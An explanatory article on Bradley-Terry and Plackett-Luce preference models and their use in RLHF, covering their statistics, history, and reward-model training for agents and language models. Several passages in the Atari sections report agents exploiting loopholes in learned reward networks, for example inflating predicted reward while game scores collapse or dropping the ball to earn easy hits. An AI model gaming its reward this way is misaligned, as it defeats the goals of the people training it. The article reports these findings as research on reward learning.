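# Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce preference models in RLHF and direct preference optimisation

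## What are the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models?

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that one item wins a comparison against another. Each item has a single number for its strength, and the probability depends only on the two items' numbers. The Plackett-Luce model extends the formula from pairs to whole rankings. Statisticians have fitted these models to chess results, wine tastings, journal citations and car races. Developers of language models now use them to turn people's judgments of text into a training signal.

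A person reads a prompt x and two responses, y1 and y2, and picks the better one. The developer uses many such picks to infer a reward r(x, y), a number that represents how good response y is as a reply to x. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate neural network, the reward model, to output that number, and then trains the language model to write responses that score well. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer skips the separate network and fits the language model to the picks directly. The standard forms of both methods use the Bradley-Terry formula to relate rewards to choices, so a fault in the formula can affect both.

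### Why people compare instead of scoring

Scores seem to be always at least as informative as comparisons. A mark out of 100 can take a hundred values, while a choice between two responses is one bit. Anyone can also sort marks into an ordering, and by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, sorting cannot add information.

The flaw is the unstated assumption that people err in the same way whether they score or compare. The experiments in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) show that they do not. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) tested a variety of tasks and found that a single score was often significantly noisier, on average, than a single comparison. Comparisons gave more accurate estimates when their noise was low enough to make up for the detail they leave out, so whether comparing is better depends on the task.

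One source of the extra noise is the judge's mood. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, described a judge who compares two specimens of handwriting while in a generous mood. Both seem a little better than usual, so the mood largely cancels out. It would not cancel out between two marks given on different days. Thurstone also described an effect in the opposite direction, in which an unusually fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse, though he thought this effect was slight for things as complex as handwriting.

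### The two formulas

For a given prompt x, the Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers y1 to y2 is

P(y1 ≻ y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It equals 1/2 at zero, approaches 1 for large positive inputs and approaches 0 for large negative ones. If the two rewards are r1 and r2, the probability that the first response wins is σ(r1 − r2) = e^(r1)/(e^(r1) + e^(r2)). The odds of a win are then e^(r1 − r2), so the gap in reward is the logarithm of the odds. A gap of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1.

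Plackett-Luce builds a ranking from the top down. The person picks the best of K responses, each with probability proportional to e^r, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest by the same rule, and carries on until none are left:

P(y1 ≻ y2 ≻ … ≻ yK) = ∏ₖ e^(r(x, yₖ)) / (e^(r(x, yₖ)) + … + e^(r(x, yK))), with k running from 1 to K.

The Plackett-Luce model reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are only two items to rank (K = 2), which is why Nagpal (2025) uses the two names interchangeably in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*.

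If three responses A, B and C have rewards 1, 0 and −1, A beats B with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. B beats C with the same probability because the reward gap is the same, and A beats C with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88. To produce the ranking A, B, C, a person must first pick A from all three, with probability e/(e + 1 + e^(−1)) = 2.718/4.086 ≈ 0.665, and then pick B over C, with probability 0.731. The ranking that matches the rewards therefore has probability of about 0.665 × 0.731 ≈ 0.49.

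| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 |

The probabilities of the three rankings that place A above B add up to 0.731, the same as the pairwise probability. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, proves that a given order of some items always has the same probability whether people rank those items alone or as part of a larger set. A developer can therefore combine pairs and rankings of different lengths in one data set, although longer rankings may not be worth the annotators' effort.

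### Where the formulas came from

Several people arrived at the pairwise formula independently. The first was the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, in a paper on chess that scholars date to 1928 or 1929. Zermelo wanted to rate players in tournaments where some pairs meet more often than others, and tried the method on the New York Masters' Tournament of 1924. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo simply asserted the formula, and researchers then did little work on paired comparisons for about 25 years. Elo chess ratings are based on the same formula, though Elo may never have seen Zermelo's paper.

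Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the formula in 1952, and it is now named after them. They used positive strengths, the quantities e^r above, but advised readers to judge differences between items by the logarithms of those strengths, which fall on a linear scale (the passage appears in *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*). AI researchers call these logarithms rewards. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce used a single axiom to derive a rule for choosing from a set of any size, and in 1975 Robin Plackett introduced the model for full rankings.

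### Random utility and the sigmoid

The usual justification for modelling choices with a sigmoid starts from Thurstone's observation that the same person, shown the same pair twice, does not always choose the same way. The impression an item makes must therefore fluctuate. In the resulting model, which economists call random utility, each response has a momentary value U, equal to its reward plus random noise, and the person picks the response with the larger U.

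Suppose the noise is independent for each response and follows the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the high side. The probability that a Gumbel variable falls below g is exp(−e^(−g)). So U2 falls below a level u with probability exp(−e^(r2 − u)), and the density of U1 at u is e^(r1 − u) exp(−e^(r1 − u)). Response 1 wins when U1 lands at some u and U2 lands below it. Multiplying the two expressions and adding up over every u gives

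P(U1 > U2) = ∫ e^(r1 − u) exp(−(e^(r1) + e^(r2)) e^(−u)) du.

The substitution t = e^(−u) turns this into the integral of e^(r1) exp(−(e^(r1) + e^(r2)) t) for t from 0 to infinity, which equals e^(r1)/(e^(r1) + e^(r2)) = σ(r1 − r2). With more responses, the sum in the exponent has more terms, and the same steps give the Plackett-Luce probability of the first pick. Sorting all the noisy values from largest to smallest gives a ranking that follows the full Plackett-Luce model.

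Gumbel noise has a rationale beyond mathematical convenience. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives one that goes back to Thompson and Singh in 1967, in which an impression arises from a great many small stimuli. If the mind averages them, the impression follows a normal distribution in the limit, but if only the strongest stimulus counts, the limit is a Gumbel distribution for many common kinds of stimulus. The formula doesn't depend on this account. Hamilton and colleagues collect some two dozen derivations, including one from maximum entropy and one showing, by a count of arithmetic operations, that no simpler formula has sensible limits.

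Thurstone used normal noise. In the simplest version, where each item's noise is independent and has the same variance, the win probability is Φ((r1 − r2)/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and rewards are measured in standard deviations of the noise. Thurstone's model and Bradley-Terry usually produce very similar fits on pairs, as Hamilton and colleagues note, but they differ more when the rewards are far apart. If both are scaled so that one step of reward gives a 75% win rate, two steps give 90% under the sigmoid and 91% under the normal curve, while four steps give 98.8% and 99.7%. At four steps, the lower-reward item wins more than three times as often under Bradley-Terry. The sigmoid's practical advantage is that it keeps a simple closed form for choices among three or more options, which normal noise does not.

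### What the models assume

The probabilities depend only on differences in reward. Adding 10 to the rewards of A, B and C leaves every number in the table unchanged. Since people compare responses to the same prompt, the added constant can even vary between prompts, so r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) give the same probabilities. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing on its own, and no number of comparisons can show whether the better of two responses is good. Doubling every reward, however, raises A's chance against B from 0.73 to 0.88, because the size of the noise sets the unit of reward.

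The Bradley-Terry model also requires a strong form of transitivity. The odds of A over B, times the odds of B over C, must equal the odds of A over C. In the example that is e × e = e² ≈ 7.4, so two win rates determine the third. The statistician I. J. Good started from this multiplication rule in 1955, and Hamilton and colleagues show how the whole Bradley-Terry formula follows from it. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one, the model cannot represent the cycle. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit gives all three the same reward and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

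Individual answers can still form a cycle, because the model excludes cycles only in the underlying probabilities. If someone compares each of the three pairs in the worked example once, noise alone produces a cycle about 13% of the time. An annotator's contradictory answers can therefore be consistent with the model.

Luce's choice axiom is the assumption that has been criticised for the longest time. It implies that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing y1 and y2 is the same whatever other options are available, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Hunter shows that Plackett-Luce is equivalent to the axiom, so anyone who adopts the model also adopts the axiom. The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 with an example about recordings of Debussy and Beethoven, which later writers adapted to public transport. Suppose a traveller is equally likely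 to take a train or a red bus, and then a blue bus is added that is identical except for its colour. Under Luce's rule the three options have equal strength, so each gets probability 1/3, and the train's probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Intuitively, we would expect the train to stay at 1/2 and the two buses to split the other half. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) give a version of this example and add that empirical research has documented systematic violations of Luce's model.

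In the random utility model, the error comes from assuming that each option's noise is independent. Whatever makes a traveller favour buses on a given morning applies to both buses, so their noise should be correlated. Independent noise instead gives the second bus a separate chance of having the highest utility.

Almost any response can be reworded without changing its meaning, and Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue from this in *RLHF and IIA* that human preferences over text violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Their example is a program that guesses a person's favourite pet, with "dog", "cat" and "feline" as the possible answers. If people are evenly split between dogs and cats, the model gives "dog" a probability of 1/2 against "cat" alone but 1/3 once "feline" is added, although half of people still prefer dogs. Xu and colleagues also find that the flaw is not pronounced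 in the most common pipeline, where a developer fits a reward model to pairs and then optimises the language model against it. The bus example suggests that this is because equal rewards perfectly reproduce the even split in every pairwise choice, and the error appears only when all three options are offered together.

Developers pool answers from many annotators, so the models also assume that the noise term can cover both disagreement between annotators and each annotator's own inconsistency. Thurstone accepted pooling judges provided that the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Nagpal raises a similar concern from survival analysis, which studies how long patients live or machines run. The Plackett-Luce formula has the same form as the likelihood in Cox's proportional hazards model, in which one subject's risk is a constant multiple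 of another's at every moment. For preferences, this means that the better response is better across the whole range of opinion, so its distribution of values sits above the other's and the two never cross. This condition fails when a response that half the readers love and half detest is compared with one that everybody finds acceptable. Nagpal argues on theoretical grounds, without an experiment, that the model will probably misjudge preferences on polarising subjects. Comparisons of a single pair could not reveal the problem, because some reward gap reproduces any win rate strictly between 0 and 1.

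The basic formula does not account for ties or for an advantage to whichever response appears first on the screen. Long-established extensions handle both. Hunter describes one that multiplies the home team's strength by an extra parameter, and the same method would work for a response's position on the screen.

### Fitting rewards to choices

Rewards aren't observed, and the standard way to infer them is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose A beats B in 3 of 4 trials, and let d be A's reward minus B's. The probability of that record is proportional to σ(d)³ × (1 − σ(d)), which is largest when σ(d) = 3/4, so the fitted gap is ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

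With many items there is no closed formula for the best-fitting strengths, but Zermelo already had an iterative procedure for finding them. It starts with any positive strengths and, in each round, replaces every item's strength with its number of wins divided by a sum over its opponents. Each term in the sum is the number of times the two items met, divided by the total of their current strengths. For A and B, starting from strengths of 1/2 each, the first round gives the answer, 3/4 and 1/4. In general the procedure takes many rounds. Hunter proves that each round raises the likelihood and that the procedure converges to the best fit whenever a unique finite one exists. At that fit, every item's expected number of wins equals its actual number, a property that later connects the model with the Borda count, a voting rule.

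A finite fit does not always exist. If A wins all 4 trials, the probability of that record is σ(d)⁴, where d is the gap. This probability is 0.60 at a gap of 2 and 0.97 at a gap of 5. It keeps rising towards 1 as the gap grows, so the fitted gap goes to infinity.

Lester Ford gave the exact condition in 1957. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other, as when A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. The condition can fail in two ways. If items in two groups are never compared with each other, the data can't show how the groups rank, because shifting all the rewards in one group by the same amount leaves the likelihood unchanged. If they are compared but one group wins every time, raising all its rewards together always improves the fit, so the gap between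 the groups grows without limit.

This problem arises easily in real data. When Hunter fitted Plackett-Luce to the 36 races of the 2002 NASCAR season, four of the 87 drivers had come last in every race they entered. Their best-fitting rewards were minus infinity, so Hunter had to drop them before fitting the other 83.

Even when Ford's condition holds, the fit determines rewards only up to an added constant. Statisticians conventionally make the rewards sum to zero or fix one item's reward at zero, and the choice does not affect any prediction. An infinite gap needs a different remedy, and Glickman points to the Bayesian one, which starts with a prior distribution that makes extreme strengths improbable and updates it with the results. If the prior on the gap between A and B is a standard normal distribution, four wins out of four give a most probable gap of about 1.04, slightly smaller than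 the 1.10 that maximum likelihood gives for three wins out of four.

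## How were human comparisons first used to train deep reinforcement learning agents?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in an environment, by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action, and the training algorithm adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to maximize the total reward. A video game already has a score that can serve as the reward, but for a task like scrambling an egg, a programmer would have to write a function that computes the reward from a robot's sensor readings. If that function defines success carelessly, the agent can earn a high reward without doing what anyone wanted.

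Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the hand-written reward function with a neural network fitted to people's choices between short video clips. Deep reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, which is far too much for a person to score directly. In these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, and the network supplied the reward for all of it.

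The basic approach predates the work of Christiano and colleagues. In 2012, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag used it on small tasks, asking people to compare whole runs and learning a reward that was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. That same year, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli used short clips but simulated the human answers with a computer model, and Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues set out a formal framework for reinforcement learning from preferences. Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up to deep networks and much harder tasks. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but needed less than ten times as much human time, because short clips are quick to judge.

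### Three processes running at once

In the first process, the agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to maximise the reward the network predicts. In the second, the software cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, rates them equal or answers "can't tell". The third process refits the reward network to these answers. All three run continuously, so the reward changes while the agent learns from it.

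The agent needs a reward at every step, but a person judges a whole clip. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues added up the predicted rewards over the clip and put the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(oₜ, aₜ) is the predicted reward for taking action aₜ after observation oₜ, and R(c) = Σₜ r(oₜ, aₜ) is the total for clip c, then

P(c1 ≻ c2) = σ(R(c1) − R(c2)).

An Atari clip has 25 steps. If each step in c1 has a predicted reward 0.1 higher than the matching step in c2, the totals differ by 2.5 and the model gives c1 a 92% chance of being preferred. A single human comparison doesn't identify which of the 25 steps made the difference, so the network has to learn this from many clips that share some features and differ in others.

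Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the likelihood:

loss = −Σ [μ1 log P(c1 ≻ c2) + μ2 log P(c2 ≻ c1)],

where the sum runs over the recorded comparisons. The pair (μ1, μ2) is (1, 0) if the person chose c1 and (0, 1) if the person chose c2. A tie counts as (1/2, 1/2), which makes the loss smallest when the two totals are equal. The software discarded pairs that the person couldn't compare.

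People also press the wrong key sometimes, and may do so as often on easy pairs as on hard ones. Under the plain formula, however, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the gap in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. If someone mistakenly chooses a clip whose total reward is 10 lower, the loss for that answer is about 3 instead of about 10, and the mistake affects the network's training much less.

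In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), researchers trained three reward networks, each on a random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs. To choose which pairs to show people, the software drew about ten times as many candidates as it needed and kept those on which the three networks disagreed most. The researchers expected an answer to add little information if all three networks already predicted it.

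### What the agents learned

Christiano and colleagues mostly used tasks that already had a reward function. They hid this function from the agent and used it to score the agent at the end. They compared training on human labels with training on synthetic labels, which came from a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The contractors who provided the human labels received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds per answer.

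On eight robotics tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, 700 labels were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on one task, a four-legged robot called Ant, where they did clearly better. On that task, the contractors were told to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better on average than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to reward behaviour that usually leads to success, which gives the agent earlier guidance. The human results are weaker evidence than the synthetic ones, since each comes from a single run, and one of the researchers provided the labels for two of the tasks.

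The method had more difficulty with seven Atari games, for which it used 5,500 human labels each. With synthetic labels, it matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong and eventually came near it on Seaquest and Qbert, but it never caught up on Breakout or Space Invaders. With human labels, the Qbert agent failed to get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. On the driving game Enduro, training with human labels outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns a reward, but people gave it credit for getting closer to overtaking.

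The researchers also trained behaviour for which no reward function existed. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from another 800. The researchers judged these clips themselves, and the evidence that the training worked is video. The cost was already low. Labelling 5,000 Atari comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for computing.

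### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic labels. Collecting all the labels at the start did the most damage. As a policy improves, the agent reaches situations that the early clips did not include, and the reward network has to extrapolate. In Pong, the network sometimes captured only part of the true reward, and an agent maximising that part learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on endlessly.

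Choosing the comparisons on which the reward predictors disagreed most helped less than one might expect, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. The researchers had described this method as a crude substitute for estimating how much information each answer would provide.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested single frames in place of clips, and found that they would have needed many more comparisons to reach the same results. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame, so the researchers used the shortest clips that people could judge without spending most of the time working out what was happening.

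Another test replaced comparisons with the true total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks. Noise in human scores can't explain this result, because the totals were exact. Christiano and colleagues think the rewards varied so much in scale that the totals were hard for the network to predict. In Atari, where they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

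A follow-up a year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), supported the main findings. The researchers first trained agents to imitate an expert player and then improved them with up to 6,800 comparisons. The combination beat imitation alone in seven of nine games. Comparisons without demonstrations produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require a lot of exploration. People can only compare what the agent does, so their comparisons don't help if it never finds the interesting part of a game. The researchers also tried disagreement-based questions but dropped them after finding them no better than random ones.

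Ibarz and colleagues ran a harsher test of fixed rewards than the Pong one. They froze the reward network from a successful run and used it to train a new agent. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes in the network. The network had been trained on a full run's worth of labels, so a lack of later data can't fully explain the failure. When labelling continued during training, people could mark a loophole as bad soon after the agent began to use it, and the researchers saw no lasting exploitation.

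Human labels did clearly worse than synthetic ones in three of the games. The annotators made mistakes on 5% to 10% of pairs, slightly above the 5% error rate implied by the model, which treated 10% of answers as random. Some annotators also tried to coach the agent. In Pong and Breakout they favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball over clips in which it scored, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart.

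A program that produces synthetic labels without error gives the same answer for 10 points against 11 as for 10 against 100. Bradley-Terry infers the size of a gap from how often people choose the worse option, so perfectly consistent answers don't reveal it. Ibarz and colleagues think this contributed to a score of only about 500 on Seaquest, compared with 12,400 for the same algorithm trained on the game's own score. The agent learned to shoot enemies but not to bring rescued divers to the surface, which is worth far more.

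### Do people add up rewards or judge decisions?

All this work assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people respond to how good the decisions were. If an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, a clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both total −2. The summed-reward model therefore predicts an even split, but most people would surely pick the first clip.

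Their alternative uses regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible play. Let V*(s) be the most total reward that an agent could still expect from situation s. When actions have predictable results,

regret(c) = V*(start) − (R(c) + V*(end)), and P(c1 ≻ c2) = σ(regret(c2) − regret(c1)).

The clip that moves towards the goal has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, for two wasted steps and two more to undo them, so the model gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred. When luck plays a part, the full formula scores each action by its expected result, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

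Knox and colleagues also argue for regret mathematically. They prove that unlimited answers from a person who judges by regret always determine which policies are best, while answers based on summed reward may not. For example, changing the penalty of 1 per step into a bonus of 1 adds the same amount to every clip of the same length, so no comparison changes, but the best policy is now to stay away from the goal. Christiano and colleagues had avoided this problem by removing early endings from their tasks, though mainly to keep the endings from giving away information about the goal.

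Knox and colleagues tested how people judge by teaching participants a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, with known gains and costs in dollars. After dropping participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for random guessing. These losses correspond to giving a typical answer a probability of about 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50, so the regret model fitted better, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

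With roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model, but with about 180 or more, both always did. The result comes from a single grid world whose rewards the participants had just learned, so it is hard to say how far it carries over to other tasks.

Two things may explain why the 2017 method worked so well even if people judge by regret. The first is that the instructions told contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which comes close to asking for summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives the second. The advantage A*(s, a) of an action is zero if the action is the best available and negative otherwise, and a clip's regret is minus the sum of its advantages. A network fitted to regret-based answers under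 the summed-reward formula therefore learns advantages, which the method then uses as rewards. This is mostly harmless, because an agent that maximises exact advantages follows the same best policies as one that maximises the true reward. But if the fit is imperfect and the learned values along a loop add up to more than zero, the agent does best by going round the loop for ever.

### Learning the policy directly from regret

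If comparisons reveal advantages, a developer may not need a reward network at all. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from a version of reinforcement learning that pays the agent a bonus, with weight α, for keeping its choices varied. A known result for that setting is A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s), where π* is the best policy. An action that the best policy rarely takes is one with a large cost. Substituting this into the regret model gives

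P(c1 ≻ c2) = σ(α Σₜ γᵗ log π(a1ₜ|s1ₜ) − α Σₜ γᵗ log π(a2ₜ|s2ₜ)),

where γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. The only unknown is the policy, so maximum likelihood can fit it to the comparisons with no reward network and no trial and error. The probabilities of all actions in a situation must also add up to 1, which rules out the free constant that troubles summed reward.

Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks. With one comparison for every two clips, it did better on five of the six than a method that learns a reward first. When the robots learned from images, the two did about equally well on most tasks with the same number of labels, but the new method trained 1.6 times as fast with less than a quarter of the parameters. The labels came from a program that judged by estimated regret, so the results show that the method works when its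 assumption holds.

Hejna and colleagues also tested their method on real human preferences, with only 100 or 500 comparisons per data set, and the results were mixed. It scored 109 on one hopping-robot data set, where the method that learns a reward first scored 89, but 48 against 72 on one walking-robot data set. They suspect that the walking-robot labels did not follow regret, because a single person had made them using a rule planned in advance.

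### Can people follow either model?

The regret model assumes that people know what the best play would have been, which is doubtful for a hard task. Other models assume less knowledge. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models people as comparing the reward in each clip plus their own estimate of what its final situation is worth. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, use a similar model in which people only have to guess how well the agent they are watching will do next. A viewer can see that a robot is heading for the goal without knowing the best route. Their algorithm, which does not use a reward network, beat three others without one in most of the robot-control and language-model training settings, by larger margins on longer tasks. These results do not directly test which model describes people best.

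Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the delivery game again to test whether people could adapt to the model instead. When the screen displayed each clip's total reward, people's choices moved towards the summed-reward model, and when it displayed regret, they moved towards the regret model, although nobody had told them to use the numbers. Teaching people to calculate either quantity also moved their choices towards the corresponding model. Only the training in summed reward carried over to an unfamiliar game. The researchers suspect this was due to fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate. These shifts suggest that neither model describes a fixed feature of human judgement, and that developers have to include the effects of the instructions and the screen when they model preferences.

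For a language model that answers one prompt and stops, the two models give the same result. Both responses start from the same prompt, so V*(start) cancels, and nothing follows them, so V*(end) is zero, which leaves only the difference in reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for language models has this single-step form. In a longer conversation the two models can differ again, because a clarifying question may earn little reward itself but still be the best next reply. Developers have usually trained on such conversations as if nothing came after the current reply. Knox and colleagues point out that this is arbitrary if the network has learned a reward but correct if it has learned an advantage, which already accounts for later turns.

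## How does a reward model for a language model learn from pairs?

When researchers moved the method from games to text, a prompt replaced the game situation and a whole response replaced the video clip. The reward model gives the whole response one score, so it no longer has to divide credit among 25 steps. But scoring text requires knowledge of language, and a few thousand comparisons are far too few to teach a network that. Researchers therefore build the reward model from a language model already trained on a large body of text.

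### From story endings to assistants

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Annotators chose the best of four continuations of a passage, so the loss used the Plackett-Luce probability of the first pick. About 5,000 choices were enough to teach the model to continue stories in a positive tone, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

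Summaries were harder, and after 60,000 human choices the models had become "smart copiers" that took whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant openings. People preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to the first three sentences of the article. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators looked for copied text as a quick check on accuracy. On summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with the annotators on only 46% of the four-way choices, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

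Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) put more work into the labels in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained their annotators, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. The annotators then agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, did so 43% of the time. Some of the improvement came from the models trained with comparisons writing longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowered their win rates by about five points.

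*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to requests typed by OpenAI's customers, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors as annotators to rank four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, then split the rankings into pairs. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which is the same size but did not have this training, 85% of the time. The reward model predicted 72% of choices by the annotators who had supplied its training data and 70% of choices by other annotators. It was about as accurate as another annotator would have been, since two annotators agreed about 73% of the time.

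Anthropic's researchers had annotators talk with an assistant and choose between two replies at every turn (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For the harmlessness set, annotators tried to provoke the assistant and picked the more harmful reply. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, because a helpful answer to a dangerous request is also harmful. Training on both sets largely fixed this.

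Bai and colleagues collected the last 22,000 helpfulness comparisons in a weekly cycle. Each week they retrained the reward model and the assistant, then collected more choices from annotators using the new assistant. Annotators rated the resulting assistants significantly higher. Ziegler and colleagues had also found that collecting new labels during training helped with summaries, where people preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time. It made no difference on the simpler story task.

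### How a language model becomes a reward model

A language model turns the text so far into a vector of numbers at each token (a word or piece of a word), and its final layer converts each vector into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers remove that layer and attach a scalar head, which computes

r(x, y) = w · h + b.

Here h is the vector at the last token of the response, and w and b are new parameters that usually start at random values. In the GPT-2 model above, h has 1,280 entries, so the head adds 1,281 parameters to the model's 774 million. Training adjusts the head and the network beneath it together. Developers use the last token because each token's vector depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last one can reflect the whole response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes it as standard to use the output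 at the last token and discard the rest.

The network scores the chosen and rejected responses separately. If Δ = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected), the loss for the pair is

loss = −log σ(Δ).

The loss for each pair is −log σ(Δ), the negative log of the Bradley-Terry probability of the annotator's choice, where Δ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. Its slope is −(1 − σ(Δ)) with respect to the chosen response's reward and +(1 − σ(Δ)) with respect to the rejected one's. Each update therefore pushes the two rewards apart in proportion to 1 − σ(Δ), the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice. This probability is about 0.05 if the chosen response leads by 3, 0.5 if the two are level and about 0.95 if the chosen response trails by 3, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model orders wrongly.

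Because maximum likelihood matches predicted win rates to observed ones, the difference in reward between two responses should, in a well-fitted model, predict how often people prefer one to the other. Bai and colleagues found that the predicted and observed rates matched very well for a model trained only on helpfulness data, while a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident.

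The same arithmetic makes the loss sensitive to bad labels. If the network correctly scores one response 3 points above the other, but the annotator chose the worse one by mistake, the pair gets a weight of 0.95. Christiano and colleagues included an allowance for random answers in their loss, which the standard loss for language models omits.

### Why training usually stops after one pass

Developers usually train the reward model on each comparison only once, because on a second pass the network can lower the loss by memorising the choice instead of predicting it. Most pairs have a single label, so the loss keeps falling as the network widens the gap between the chosen response's reward and the other's. By the second pass, many of the pairs with the largest weights in the gradient are likely to be ones where the annotator made a mistake or had unusual taste.

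Ouyang and colleagues' reward model overfitted even within one pass over the training data, because each ranked response appeared in several scattered pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), training with one pass through the data is still the most common practice. The evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with a range of settings, and eight of the best 18 were trained on the data twice. The second pass did not necessarily make them worse for training a language model.

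### What the policy maximises

Once the reward model is ready, its parameters stay fixed while the policy π trains against it. The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy π_ref, usually a model that has already learned to imitate good responses. The aim is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

Both averages are over prompts x from a data set and responses y that the policy generates. For this stage, researchers have mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO samples responses, scores them, and adjusts the policy in small steps to make those that scored higher than expected more likely. This stage needs prompts but no new human labels.

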